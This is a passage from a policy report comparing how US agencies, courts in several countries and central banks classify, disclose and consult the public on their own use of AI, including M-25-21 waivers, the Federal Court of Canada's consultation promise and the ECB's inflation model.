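The duty applies only to high-impact AI, so the easiest way to avoid it is to decide that a tool is not high-impact. M-25-21 presumes that fifteen kinds of use are high-impact, from medical diagnosis to the detection of benefit fraud. However, the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, and whether a tool does so is usually disputed. The 2024 presumption was wider, covering AI that served to "control or significantly influence" an outcome, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

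Agencies can also now decide more easily that a listed use does not count. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could make that decision, and had to base it on a documented risk assessment and report it to OMB within 30 days. Now another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the reasons only if it asks. The agency must still publish a summary of each decision.

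Agencies often argue that a tool is not a principal basis because a person reviews its output. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the argument continues. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised departments that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, provided that an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, according to the technology news site FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasons that the official's own review then justifies the decision.

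That position is coherent if the review is real. But an official who independently evaluates every applicant saves little time by using the software, so real review is least likely where the tool is most useful. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that an AI summary or recommendation could weigh heavily on who gets a job and still escape the safeguards. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls the same defence a fallacy when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses it for its surveillance tools. Here too, a log of how often officials depart from the AI's advice would be good evidence of whether the review is real.

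Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, has suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, she argued that this is much easier to determine than whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision. Her test would also cover many minor tools, which is presumably why OMB preferred a narrower one.

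Officials can disagree about whether a system is high-impact even when its purpose, such as fraud detection, is on OMB's list. In January 2026 the Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and also found that the agency had left the pilot out of its public inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies high-impact uses.

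M-25-21 exempts even high-impact pilots from its safeguards. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, which must be "of limited scale and duration", but the memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. People should be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency should apply the safeguards where practicable. The 2024 memorandum excluded only the evaluation of products before purchase and the testing needed to comply with the memorandum itself. Agencies can use pilots to decide real cases, so the new exemption allows them to affect people before offering them any way to comment.

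Finally, a chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular tool after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* reviewed about 20 agency compliance plans. Most described a process for granting waivers, but no agency stated that it had granted one.

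By April 2026 the Department of Energy had waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it had not classified the tool as high-impact. An agency has little need for a waiver if it can determine that a tool is not high-impact.

An October 2026 update to DHS's AI policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's own directive, including its bans on particular uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). This power is broader than the one in OMB's memorandum, which allows waivers only of its minimum safeguards, and only for one tool at a time.

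### What the inventory records

Federal agencies outside the Defense Department and the intelligence services must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses, and the agencies classed 445 of them, about 12%, as high-impact. Brookings, a Washington research institute, reports a 69% increase over 2024, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 105% because it starts from a lower figure for 2024.

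OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report in the inventory what steps they have taken to consult end users and the public and to incorporate their feedback, but only for high-impact uses that are fully deployed. A single question covers both groups, so an agency that had consulted only its own staff could still report that it had taken steps. The question also doesn't ask whether the consultation took place before the tool went into use.

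The website AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* has tallied the answers from OMB's data file for all 445 high-impact uses.

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and feedback | 47 | 81 | 0 | 317 |
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

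The 317 blanks make the agencies look worse than they were, because many of the 445 uses were not yet deployed and agencies did not have to answer for them. Of the 128 answers, only 47, a little over a third, report that consultation was done. The other 81 report that it was still in progress. Agencies have to answer only for deployed tools, so most of those 81 tools were probably already in use, which would fail the first of the four tests.

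Consultation still has more completed answers than any other safeguard in the tally, including testing, probably because an option to submit feedback is much easier to provide than an appeal process. The agencies supplied all of these answers themselves, and nobody has audited them. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information about safeguards.

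### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for high-impact tools or stop using them. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had completed the work. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that did not meet the standard.

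The Environmental Protection Agency instead reclassified a records management system as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did the same with its only deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The timing looks bad, but the decisions are defensible because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

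Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice, and the 32 included tools that help FBI field offices sort threats. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the high-impact label. Across the whole 2025 inventory, agencies found that 110 uses in categories presumed to be high-impact were not.

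Several departments had not posted an updated inventory when FedScoop published its findings, including Justice and Homeland Security, which together account for 169 of the 445 high-impact uses. Homeland Security agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their faces against a database. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the current minimal standards of transparency.

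### Canada, the European Union and Australia

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has no equivalent of the 2024 American duty and requires departments to seek advice only from experts. A department must publish its impact assessment. For systems above the lowest of four impact levels, it must also have qualified experts review the system, and publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The reviewer can be a university researcher or a specialist in another government department.

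The questionnaire behind the assessment encourages wider consultation by giving departments credit for consulting people inside and outside government. A department that earns at least 80% of the available credit for safeguards has its risk score cut by 15%, which can mean lighter requirements. A department that consults nobody outside government loses some credit but breaks no rule. If a department skips the expert review, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, decides the consequences.

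The European Union's AI Act came close to requiring consultation. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private companies, to assess how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, then notify a national market surveillance authority of the results.

The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 went further. It would have required most users of high-risk AI to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give bodies such as equality and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. The final article contains no such requirement. Only a recital, which explains the law but creates no duty of its own, mentions that users could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate.

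A public body can comply with Article 27 of the EU AI Act without consulting anyone, as long as it completes the fundamental rights impact assessment and notifies the market surveillance authority. If it omits the assessment, the penalty depends partly on which country it is in, because each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined. This duty was originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

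Australia consulted the public on what safeguards a consistent legal framework for automation in government services should contain. The Attorney-General's Department published a consultation paper in November 2024 and took submissions until January 2025. A royal commission had recommended in July 2023 that the government consider such a framework, after investigating the Robodebt scheme. Under the scheme, the government estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual tax records, a method with no proper legal basis, and demanded repayment of debts that many of them did not owe.

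That consultation was open to everyone, but it concerned future legislation and did not oblige any agency to ask the public about a particular tool. A duty to do so might have helped with Robodebt, because recipients with irregular earnings could have used their payslips to show why a yearly average would not match what they earned in a given fortnight.

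## How have courts consulted on their own use of AI?

The American and Canadian policies govern departments and agencies, not judges, so courts in both countries decide for themselves whether to use AI and whom to consult first. Courts and their advisers have often consulted on how lawyers use AI, but seldom on how judges use it.

### Rules for lawyers and rules for judges

Lawyers' use of AI became an urgent issue because some filed documents citing cases that do not exist. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body, consulted on the use of AI to prepare court documents, and the Bar Council, which represents nearly 18,000 barristers, responded. In *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, Mach (2026) counted 21 courts with published guidelines for lawyers and litigants. Only three courts told her magazine, Canadian Lawyer,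 that they had rules for law clerks, who research and write for judges. There may be more, since 30 of the 51 courts surveyed did not answer.

The organised legal profession is ready to object to rules for lawyers, whereas judges tend to treat their own working methods as an internal matter. In October 2025, the New York courts announced a policy that covers every function of the state's court system. According to the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), the policy came from a committee that Zayas had formed.

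The Australian state of Victoria went further. In October 2024, its Law Reform Commission published a consultation paper on AI in the state's courts and tribunals, and anyone could comment. Curran (2024) wrote in a personal submission that the risks were small and reversible, except for a few uses close to the exercise of judicial power. But the commission only advises the state government and does not run a court, so it could not promise that judges would act on the responses.

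### The Federal Court of Canada's promise

Canada's Federal Court published two documents on 20 December 2023. In one, it told lawyers and litigants to declare any AI-generated content in their filings. In the other, it set out how it might use AI itself and promised to consult the public first. The legal news service Law360 (2024) believed that no other Canadian court had disclosed such a policy.

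The Federal Court's policy committed it to hold a public consultation before using AI in its judgments and orders, and to consult "the relevant stakeholders" before any other specific use that might affect the profession or the public. Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024) records that both commitments were already in the 2023 text. They differ in who can take part, because the court decides who the stakeholders are.

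The court had consulted lawyers and other experts that autumn, but not everyone was satisfied. A committee of judges, private lawyers and government lawyers planned to discuss the draft guidance on 17 November 2023 but ran out of time, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2023). The association's section for administrative, human rights, labour and constitutional law had not yet reviewed the draft, and Chief Justice Paul Crampton extended the deadline.

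The association sent its comments on 24 November. It told the court that the draft defined AI too broadly, and that making lawyers disclose how they had used AI could expose privileged information and prejudice the court against their arguments. It saw no need for lawyers to certify that they had checked AI-assisted text, because they already have professional duties to the court. Law360 reported that the association also asked for a wider and longer consultation. The court published its final documents 26 days after the association sent its comments.

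Crampton's office replied that the notice drew on two years of work by the court's technology committee and on feedback from experts and stakeholders. It added that the draft the association had published was out of date. The court had changed some of its positions by the final notice, which required a declaration only for AI that generates new content. After intellectual property lawyers opposed the idea, the court also decided not to require senior lawyers to sign off on AI use, according to the Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025).

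The lawyers' comments had some effect, but only on the rules for lawyers. None of the objections that Law360 reported concerned the judges' own use of AI. The court settled its promise to the public without asking the public about it, and did not define "public consultation". Casavant, Menard and Pulla (2024) criticised that omission in *AI’s Use in Federal Courts Isn’t ‘Potential.’ It’s Happening*. Either a six-week call for letters or a single town-hall meeting would satisfy the promise.

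### From a translation pilot to routine use

The 2023 policy also announced a pilot of AI translation for the court's decisions. The court needed the help because a law passed that June required it to issue precedential decisions in English and French at the same time. By May 2025 the service that runs the federal courts had a backlog of 2,400 untranslated decisions, which it expected to reach 3,000, and was dealing with a 10% cut to its operating budget.

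By then the court was using neural translation tools tailored to immigration cases and to general files. The judges told the bar that the tools were highly accurate but that human reviewers still had to catch critical errors.

From 3 February to 20 March 2025, the court consulted the public on its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030. In the Canadian Bar Association's *Public Consultation* (2025), the association's intellectual property section applauded the court for not using generative AI to write decisions. The section also asked, "Will AI be used in translation?" and whether staff were using office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. The court had announced its AI translation pilot fifteen months earlier, but some of the lawyers who follow the court most closely did not know about it.

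The Federal Court restated its policy on 29 September 2025. The promise about judgments was unchanged, but the announcement of the translation pilot had moved to a footnote, and the main text now reported that AI tools were assisting the court's translators. The translation service had set up a quality control system, and the court disclosed the change, which is more than many agencies do. Still, the pledge to consult stakeholders probably applied, because a mistranslated judgment can mislead anyone who relies on it. The restated policy mentions consultations on the court's principles but none on the translation tools.

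### The bench memos and the dam

Schmitz (2025), in *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers*, reported on the next step, which Crampton discussed shortly before he retired in October 2025. The court was trying out AI for bench memos, the briefings that clerks prepare for judges before a hearing. It had AI and clerks write memos on the same topics, then asked a number of judges to identify which was which. In almost a quarter of the cases, the judges thought the AI memo was better.

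Crampton did not say how many judges or memos were involved, or how the other cases divided between a preference for the clerk and no preference. The result shows that AI available in 2025 could sometimes beat a trained clerk, though the clerks may well have won overall. He stressed that the clerks were not yet using AI to draft their memos.

The court's motive was its workload. It received about 6,000 immigration cases a year in the five years before the pandemic and projected 32,000 for 2025, with no additional judges to hear them. The extra cases meant more memos for each clerk, and the clerks were already at their limit.

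Crampton said the court was not yet ready to consult the bar and the public about automated decision-making tools. Judges agreed among themselves not to let AI draft their decisions, and he believed courts across Canada were doing the same. But he called the resistance "a dam that is eventually going to burst" and said the court had to prepare.

The English requirement to consult at a formative stage is a reason for the court to ask the public early, although until it has a proposal the public has little to comment on, and a general question about AI in courts would attract general answers. The court was already trying to train AI for the memos and had begun comparing the results. If it consults only after clerks have come to depend on the tool, it will be inviting comments on a choice it has already made, as Haringey did.

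### Where does making a judgment begin?

The promise covers the court's "judgments and orders", its reasons, and its "determination of the issues raised by the parties". Judges elsewhere already use AI for tasks that come close to this. Before a hearing, the Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez feeds the filings into a tool that produces a timeline of the case and a list of the claims (Wu, *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, 2026). English judges write their judgments as usual, then take AI suggestions on how to anonymise them (New Law Journal, *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench*, 2026).

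Murph's *Guardrails First* (2026) reports that two US federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Xavier Neals, acknowledged in October 2025 that their staff had used AI to draft orders. The orders misidentified people and misquoted state law, and neither had gone through the usual review in the judge's chambers.

Crampton said the court's restriction did not cover spellcheckers and editing tools. He was much less sure about a judge having AI cut their own 30-page draft to 15 pages, because choosing what to leave out affects the substance of the decision. The table below applies the promise's wording to each task.

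| Task | Does the promise require public consultation? |
|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar | No |
| Translating a finished judgment | No, though stakeholders may have a claim to be heard |
| Suggesting which names to remove from a finished judgment | Probably not |
| Preparing a timeline of the case before the hearing | Unclear |
| Writing a bench memo | Unclear |
| Cutting a judge's draft from 30 pages to 15 | Probably |
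| Drafting the reasons | Yes |

The Federal Court could decide when to consult by borrowing the test in its updated notice to lawyers (Federal Court, 2024). The notice requires a declaration when the role of AI "resembles that of a co-author". Lawyers need not declare AI that only suggests changes or criticises a draft, if a person considers the suggestions and makes the changes by hand. By this test, the shortened draft would need a consultation because AI would have produced the final wording. A bench memo would not, unless the judge copied passages from it into the reasons.

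A memo can influence a case even if none of its sentences appear in the judgment, because it affects which arguments the judge sees first and which ones look weak, so authorship is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a Canadian official refuses a visa after reading an AI summary of the application. Under the government's directive, the department must already have assessed that system and published the results. If the applicant then goes to the Federal Court, a judge could prepare the case from an AI summary without the court having consulted anyone, under the narrow reading of the court's promise to consult.

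The phrase about determining the issues supports a wider reading, and the court would avoid a damaging argument later by adopting it now.

### What the court did in 2026

In August 2026 a legal research company, Courtready.ca, told the court that it had checked nearly 2,500 decisions published since January 2025 and found 38 that paired a case name with the wrong reference code. The company considered this a very high rate of accuracy. It reported the errors partly because its co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, did not want readers to blame them on AI and wrongly conclude that the court had used it. Alan Diner, who had made the court's video explaining the AI declaration to lawyers and was by then chief justice, said the court would review and correct the decisions.

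*Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) still described the promise to consult as the Federal Court's position and reported no consultation under it. The court did not take part in the Canadian Lawyer survey, so the public record of its own use of AI in 2026 is largely the September 2025 notice.

Other Canadian judges moved faster. Twenty-two judges of the Superior Court of Quebec volunteered to use Microsoft AI tools from December 2025 to March 2026, under a rule against drafting rulings with them. Of those who answered the court's questions afterwards, 89% had used the tools to revise text and 63% for "drafting assistance", which may conflict with the rule. The court documented fewer than ten invented answers in 893 sessions, and 84% of respondents said the tools were useful and did not reduce their independent judgment. That is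 weak evidence of independence, because the judges were volunteers assessing themselves. The Quebec Court of Appeal ran a smaller experiment with AI legal software and was worried enough afterwards to bar its judges and clerks from using such tools.

Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines in September that allow AI to support a judge's work but not to replace reasoning, the assessment of evidence or deliberation, according to Saint-Arnaud (2026) in *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*.

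The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, changed the direction of its national guidance the following month. Its first edition, *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024), opened with a preamble against delegating judicial decisions. The second edition, of October 2026, encourages judges to use AI and lists appropriate, high-risk and inappropriate uses. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, explains that individual judges will not normally have to disclose their use of AI, any more than they would disclose help from a clerk or a spellchecker. The court itself must be open about its tools and how it approved them.

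For the Federal Court, this arrangement makes the promise harder to check. Crampton thought judges should not decide individually whether to use AI, because public confidence in the whole court was at stake. The court also knows that a disclosure rule can reveal little. At a meeting of immigration lawyers, more than half of those present said they used AI, yet the court had received only four or five declarations at the last count before May 2025.

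### India's draft regulations

India's Supreme Court published 35 pages of draft regulations on the use of AI in courts on 3 June 2026, according to *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026). The regulations would apply to every court and tribunal in the country. The court's AI committee invited comments from stakeholders and the general public until 20 June. This gave people 17 days, half the time the White House budget office had allowed for its draft memorandum on government AI.

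Regulation 20, the main limit in the Indian Supreme Court's draft regulations on AI in courts, prohibits judicial outcomes reached through an algorithm "alone" or "solely on the basis of AI-generated information". This is less strict than the ban described in The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), which covers any use of AI to reach judicial outcomes, including judgments, sentences and findings on whether a witness is credible. The draft also permits AI to summarise pleadings and research the law, with approval and human supervision. A judge could therefore read an AI summary, agree with it and sign the order without breaking the rule. The court could defend the order by arguing that a human reviewed the result, as an American agency could under the term "principal basis".

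The draft is stronger on oversight after approval. It would create an AI committee in every High Court and a permanent regulatory authority under a Supreme Court judge, and require an audit of each tool at least once a year. The audits would be in-house, so outsiders would depend on the courts to report their own problems.

Lawyers' groups responded to the consultation. Live Law's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported on 18 July, four weeks after the closing date, that the Supreme Court Advocates on Record Association had urged caution in deploying AI in the judicial system. The association represents the lawyers entitled to file cases in the Supreme Court.

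The regulations were still a draft in late November, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Jagran (2026), but courts were already using AI. They were translating judgments into more than 15 languages with software called SUVAS, and many judges were using AI for research and for dictating orders. The Kerala High Court, which adopted its own AI policy in 2025, had made an AI tool compulsory for recording witness statements across the state. If the Supreme Court tightens the rules in response to comments, it will have to change habits that courts formed while the draft was pending.

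### England and Wales, and Brazil

The judges of England and Wales published a finished policy, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), dated 9 October. It describes the approach as "cautious but positive" and is meant for senior judges working with the court service and the Ministry of Justice. The statement bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. Judges may use only approved tools with web access switched off, and they remain responsible for anything that AI generates.

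Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement after pilots that included summarising documents, transcribing, redacting and building chronologies. A steering group under the lead AI judge must now assess legal, ethical and security questions before any new product or use goes ahead. The summary in Scottish Legal News' *England* describes the testing, training and review in some detail but mentions no public consultation. English lawyers, by contrast, were asked for their views on AI in the documents they prepare. The English arrangement is better than a single public hearing in one respect, because the steering group must review each new use that is proposed.

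Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises the country's courts, held a public hearing on AI in September 2024 and adopted its rules, Resolution 615, in March 2025. The resolution sorts AI tools by risk, bans some uses and requires human supervision. It also created a national committee with members from outside the judiciary, including lawyers, prosecutors and public defenders.

The Brazilian resolution treats AI that helps write judicial decisions as low-risk, as long as the judge supervises it and settles the final text. In Canada, by contrast, the Federal Court's promise of public consultation would apply to the same task. Brazil's hearing did not give people a say on each tool before it came into use, because it covered general rules for all the tools at once and courts there were already using AI under a 2020 resolution.

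### Pennsylvania's sentencing tool

The most thorough public argument over a tool for judges took place in Pennsylvania and concerned a simple formula. In 2010 the state legislature ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing, which writes the state's sentencing guidelines, to adopt a risk-assessment instrument. These instruments use facts like age and criminal record to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. The legislature intended the instrument to help judges choose sentences and identify people suited to alternatives to prison.

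The commission had to publish its proposals and hold public hearings before adopting them, and the process took nine years. Early versions of the tool counted previous arrests, which partly reflect where the police patrol, and the commission later counted convictions instead. It revised its proposal again after hearings in 2018, where most speakers opposed the tool. Many argued that even convictions would carry racial disparities in policing into sentencing. The commission postponed its vote and adopted a final version in September 2019, which took effect the following year.

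The final instrument identifies people whose estimated risk is unusually low or high and prompts the judge to obtain fuller information about them, such as a probation officer's report. It does not recommend a sentence. A judge who receives the report no longer relies on the formula alone, but may still take the prompt itself as a sign that the person is dangerous.

The hearings could not stop the tool, because under the law the commission "shall adopt" one. Opponents who wanted no risk assessment at all could win delay and a weaker tool from the commission, but only the legislature could repeal the mandate. The law also protects the concessions they did win, since the commission must publish any change to the tool and hold new hearings.

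### Does judicial independence forbid it?

Judges can object that no outsider should direct how they work. A judge who had to follow public opinion on which tools to trust would be less free to reach an unpopular decision. Consulting the government is also a particular problem for the Federal Court, because the government is the opposing party when someone challenges a federal official. Casavant and colleagues ask what happens to the separation between government and courts when the government counts as a stakeholder in the court's policy. Their worry has some basis, since the Department of Justice, whose lawyers argue the government's cases there, sat on the committee that received the court's draft in 2023 and promised comments on it.

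Consulting the public on a court's use of AI need not compromise the judges' independence, because people would be commenting on a tool and not on a case. Someone who writes to the court about the error rate of a summarising system is not telling a judge who should win. Courts already accept comments on general rules that affect thousands of cases. The November 2023 minutes of the committee that writes the Federal Courts' rules show it working through comments on legal costs and planning 90 days of consultation on a broader review. Rules on costs can decide whether a person can afford to sue, yet consulting on them is not generally seen as compromising the judges. The judges can also refuse a bad suggestion, since consultation leaves the decision with the court.

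This reply works well for translation or bench memos, but less well for a tool that contains a view about who deserves what. In Pennsylvania, people who testified about how much weight a conviction should carry were arguing about punishment, which was legitimate because the legislature sets sentencing policy and the commission works under it. A court that asked the public how severe its own drafting tool should be would invite the kind of pressure that judicial independence exists to prevent. It can avoid this by asking about the tool's errors, its data and when parties will learn that a judge has relied on it. The court could also publish every submission, so that parties opposing the government can see what the Department of Justice asked for.

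Casavant and colleagues doubt that the choice to use AI belongs to the court, and ask whether Parliament should make it. A statute, unlike public comments, would bind judges, so a court that values its independence has a reason to hold a credible consultation before legislators act. Courts also need to stay independent of their suppliers. The Superior Court of Quebec warned that its tools can behave differently after the provider updates the platform, and neither judges nor the public have a say in those updates.

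### The four tests

| | Before use? | Did it change the tool? | Could it stop the tool? | Did the limits last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada, judgments | Not held yet; the court reported no such use | Nothing to change yet | Consultation is a precondition, but the court decides | The promise has stood since 2023 |
| Federal Court of Canada, translation | Only on general principles | No recorded change | No recorded opportunity | The pilot became routine |
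| India | Before the rules, but after many tools | No final text by late November 2026 | The court can still withdraw or tighten the draft | None in force yet |
| England and Wales | No public consultation reported | Does not apply | Does not apply | A steering group checks each new use |
| Brazil | Before the 2025 rules, but after many tools | The hearing concerned rules for all tools | The rules ban some uses | Rules adopted in 2025 |
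| Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes, over several drafts | No, the law required one | Changes need new hearings |

Pennsylvania's consultation was the best, partly because its formula stayed the same long enough for people to debate it. Critics could name a factor, such as arrests, and check whether the next draft still included it. A language model that writes bench memos has no such list of factors, so the Federal Court would have to show people something else, such as a sample of memos on closed cases with the judges' corrections.

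The date of a consultation matters as much as the material. The first real use would be the first AI memo that a judge reads before deciding an actual case, even if the court calls it a trial. Nothing Crampton described in October 2025 was clearly such a use, so the court could still consult in time. It would have to do so before the clerks' workload leads it to start relying on the memos.

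## Have central banks consulted on the AI they use themselves?

Central banks have invited comments on the AI that commercial banks use, but what they publish about their own AI consists mostly of research papers, speeches and blog posts. Nobody can appeal against an interest rate, which affects everyone who borrows or saves in the currency, whereas the losing party in a court case can usually appeal if the judge relied on a faulty AI summary. Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, which cannot choose a different supervisor.

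### From drafting assistants to forecasts

In *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) analysed a survey of 60 jurisdictions conducted in late 2024 by the Irving Fisher Committee, a statistics forum at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). They found that 88% of respondents used generative AI, mainly to produce text and code, but only a quarter had several AI projects in full production. Economic modelling and measuring the sentiment of texts made up 32% of the reported projects, finding or generating information 30%, and data work such as spotting outliers 22%.

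*Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma* (2025), by the London think tank OMFIF, reports more limited use. In its survey, 61% of central banks said that AI did not yet support their operations in any meaningful way. Both results can be true, because a bank whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts as a user in the first survey and could still be among the 61% in the second. OMFIF also held discussions with ten central banks that together manage about $6.5 trillion of assets, according to NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* (2025). OMFIF's finding that banks keep AI away from consequential decisions therefore probably applies more to investing reserves than to setting interest rates.

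Most economics departments in central banks now use machine learning alongside traditional models, according to a 2026 comparison of 31 institutions reported in Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, has a model called MILA that evaluates the public communications of euro area central banks (Cingari, 2026, *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates*). The European Central Bank (ECB) has developed an indicator called SPOT, which uses language models to estimate from financial news how likely and how severe a threat to financial stability might be. Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks* describes the study behind it.

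The ECB also supervises the euro area's largest banks. Its supervisors use Athena, a tool that searches and summarises documents, according to the consultancy Iason. Grant Thornton's *Responsible AI in Banking* adds that Athena works across several languages and that the ECB is investing in AI agents. Fraud detection is less advanced. Araujo and colleagues cite research at the Bank of Canada on spotting unusual payments, but found fewer concrete payments projects than central banks had hoped for.

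| Use | What the output feeds into | Distance from a binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, coding and translating | Staff members' own work | Far, unless the draft becomes the official text |
| Reading news and public statements | Analysis of risks and communication | Several steps, with other evidence in between |
| Forecasting inflation | The analysis prepared for an interest rate decision | One step |
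| Searching and summarising files on banks | A supervisor's view of one named bank | One step |
| Flagging unusual payments | Inquiries into particular payments | Depends on whether a person checks before anyone blocks a payment |

### The model one step from the interest rate

The best-documented tool near the top of that scale is the ECB's inflation model. It has been part of the toolkit for preparing monetary policy since the end of 2022, according to Arce, Klieber and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence*. The model is a quantile regression forest, which builds many decision trees that sort past periods by conditions such as how fast wages were growing. It runs the latest figures through every tree to find the past periods they most resemble, then uses the inflation that followed to produce a range of possible outcomes, with a probability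 for each part of the range.

The ECB and the national central banks of the euro area publish one main projection each quarter. Staff compare it with the model's range, which they update several times a quarter from about 60 indicators. If the projection is near the bottom of the range, inflation is more likely to turn out higher than projected. The projection was near the bottom for the second and fourth quarters of 2025, and inflation excluding energy and food came in 0.2 percentage points above it. The projection was more accurate when it was near the middle of the range.

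The evidence covers only four quarters, and the economists who reported it work for the bank that uses the model. But the model influences official work, because staff use it to help produce the short-term forecast and assess the risks around it.

The model's role has also grown. Staff recently added a version that estimates current economic output. In a footnote, Arce and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to capture complex patterns may reduce the need for expert judgement, and they expect such tools to increasingly inform policy decisions. An economist may welcome both developments, but they are also forms of capability creep, since the model has gained a second use and its advice may come to carry more weight. No public consultation set a limit on either.

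### Telling the public afterwards

*Density forecasts of inflation* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2023) sets out the method behind the ECB's model, and an academic journal published a later version of the paper in 2025. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, showed some of the model's results in a speech in Washington in February 2024, and the Financial Times wrote about it that month. An April 2026 blog post by Arce and colleagues refers to this earlier work but does not mention the ECB asking the public about the model.

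All of these disclosures came after the ECB had added the model to its toolkit. They belong on the third rung of Arnstein's ladder, where officials tell people what is happening. An outsider who read the 2023 paper could have sent the ECB objections, but the ECB would have had no duty to answer. Under the first of the four tests, the disclosures came too late to count as a consultation, even if the ECB had asked for comments.

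The Irving Fisher Committee's survey cannot show whether another central bank has done better at consulting the public, because none of its 30 questions concerned public consultation. It did cover policies on the use of AI. Only 5% of respondents, or about three institutions, had published one, and another 30% or so had a policy that only their staff could read. People can hardly comment on a policy they cannot see, though publishing a policy does not prove that they were consulted on it.

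Most central banks would also struggle to say which AI tools they were consulting on. Individual departments developed about two thirds of the AI projects in the survey, and a dedicated unit ran only a fifth. More than half of the banks had not yet set up an institution-wide function to govern AI. Such a bank would need to list its tools before choosing which ones to consult the public on.

### Asking about other institutions' AI

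Central banks have consulted on AI used by other organisations. In October 2022 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a discussion paper on AI and machine learning in finance. They received 54 responses and summarised them in a feedback statement a year later. Many respondents thought that a special regulatory definition of AI would not help. The statement contained no policy proposals.

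In March 2021, the Federal Reserve and four other US regulators issued a request for information on how financial firms used AI and whether existing guidance was clear enough. They extended the deadline to July after requests for more time. They were collecting evidence and did not propose a rule.

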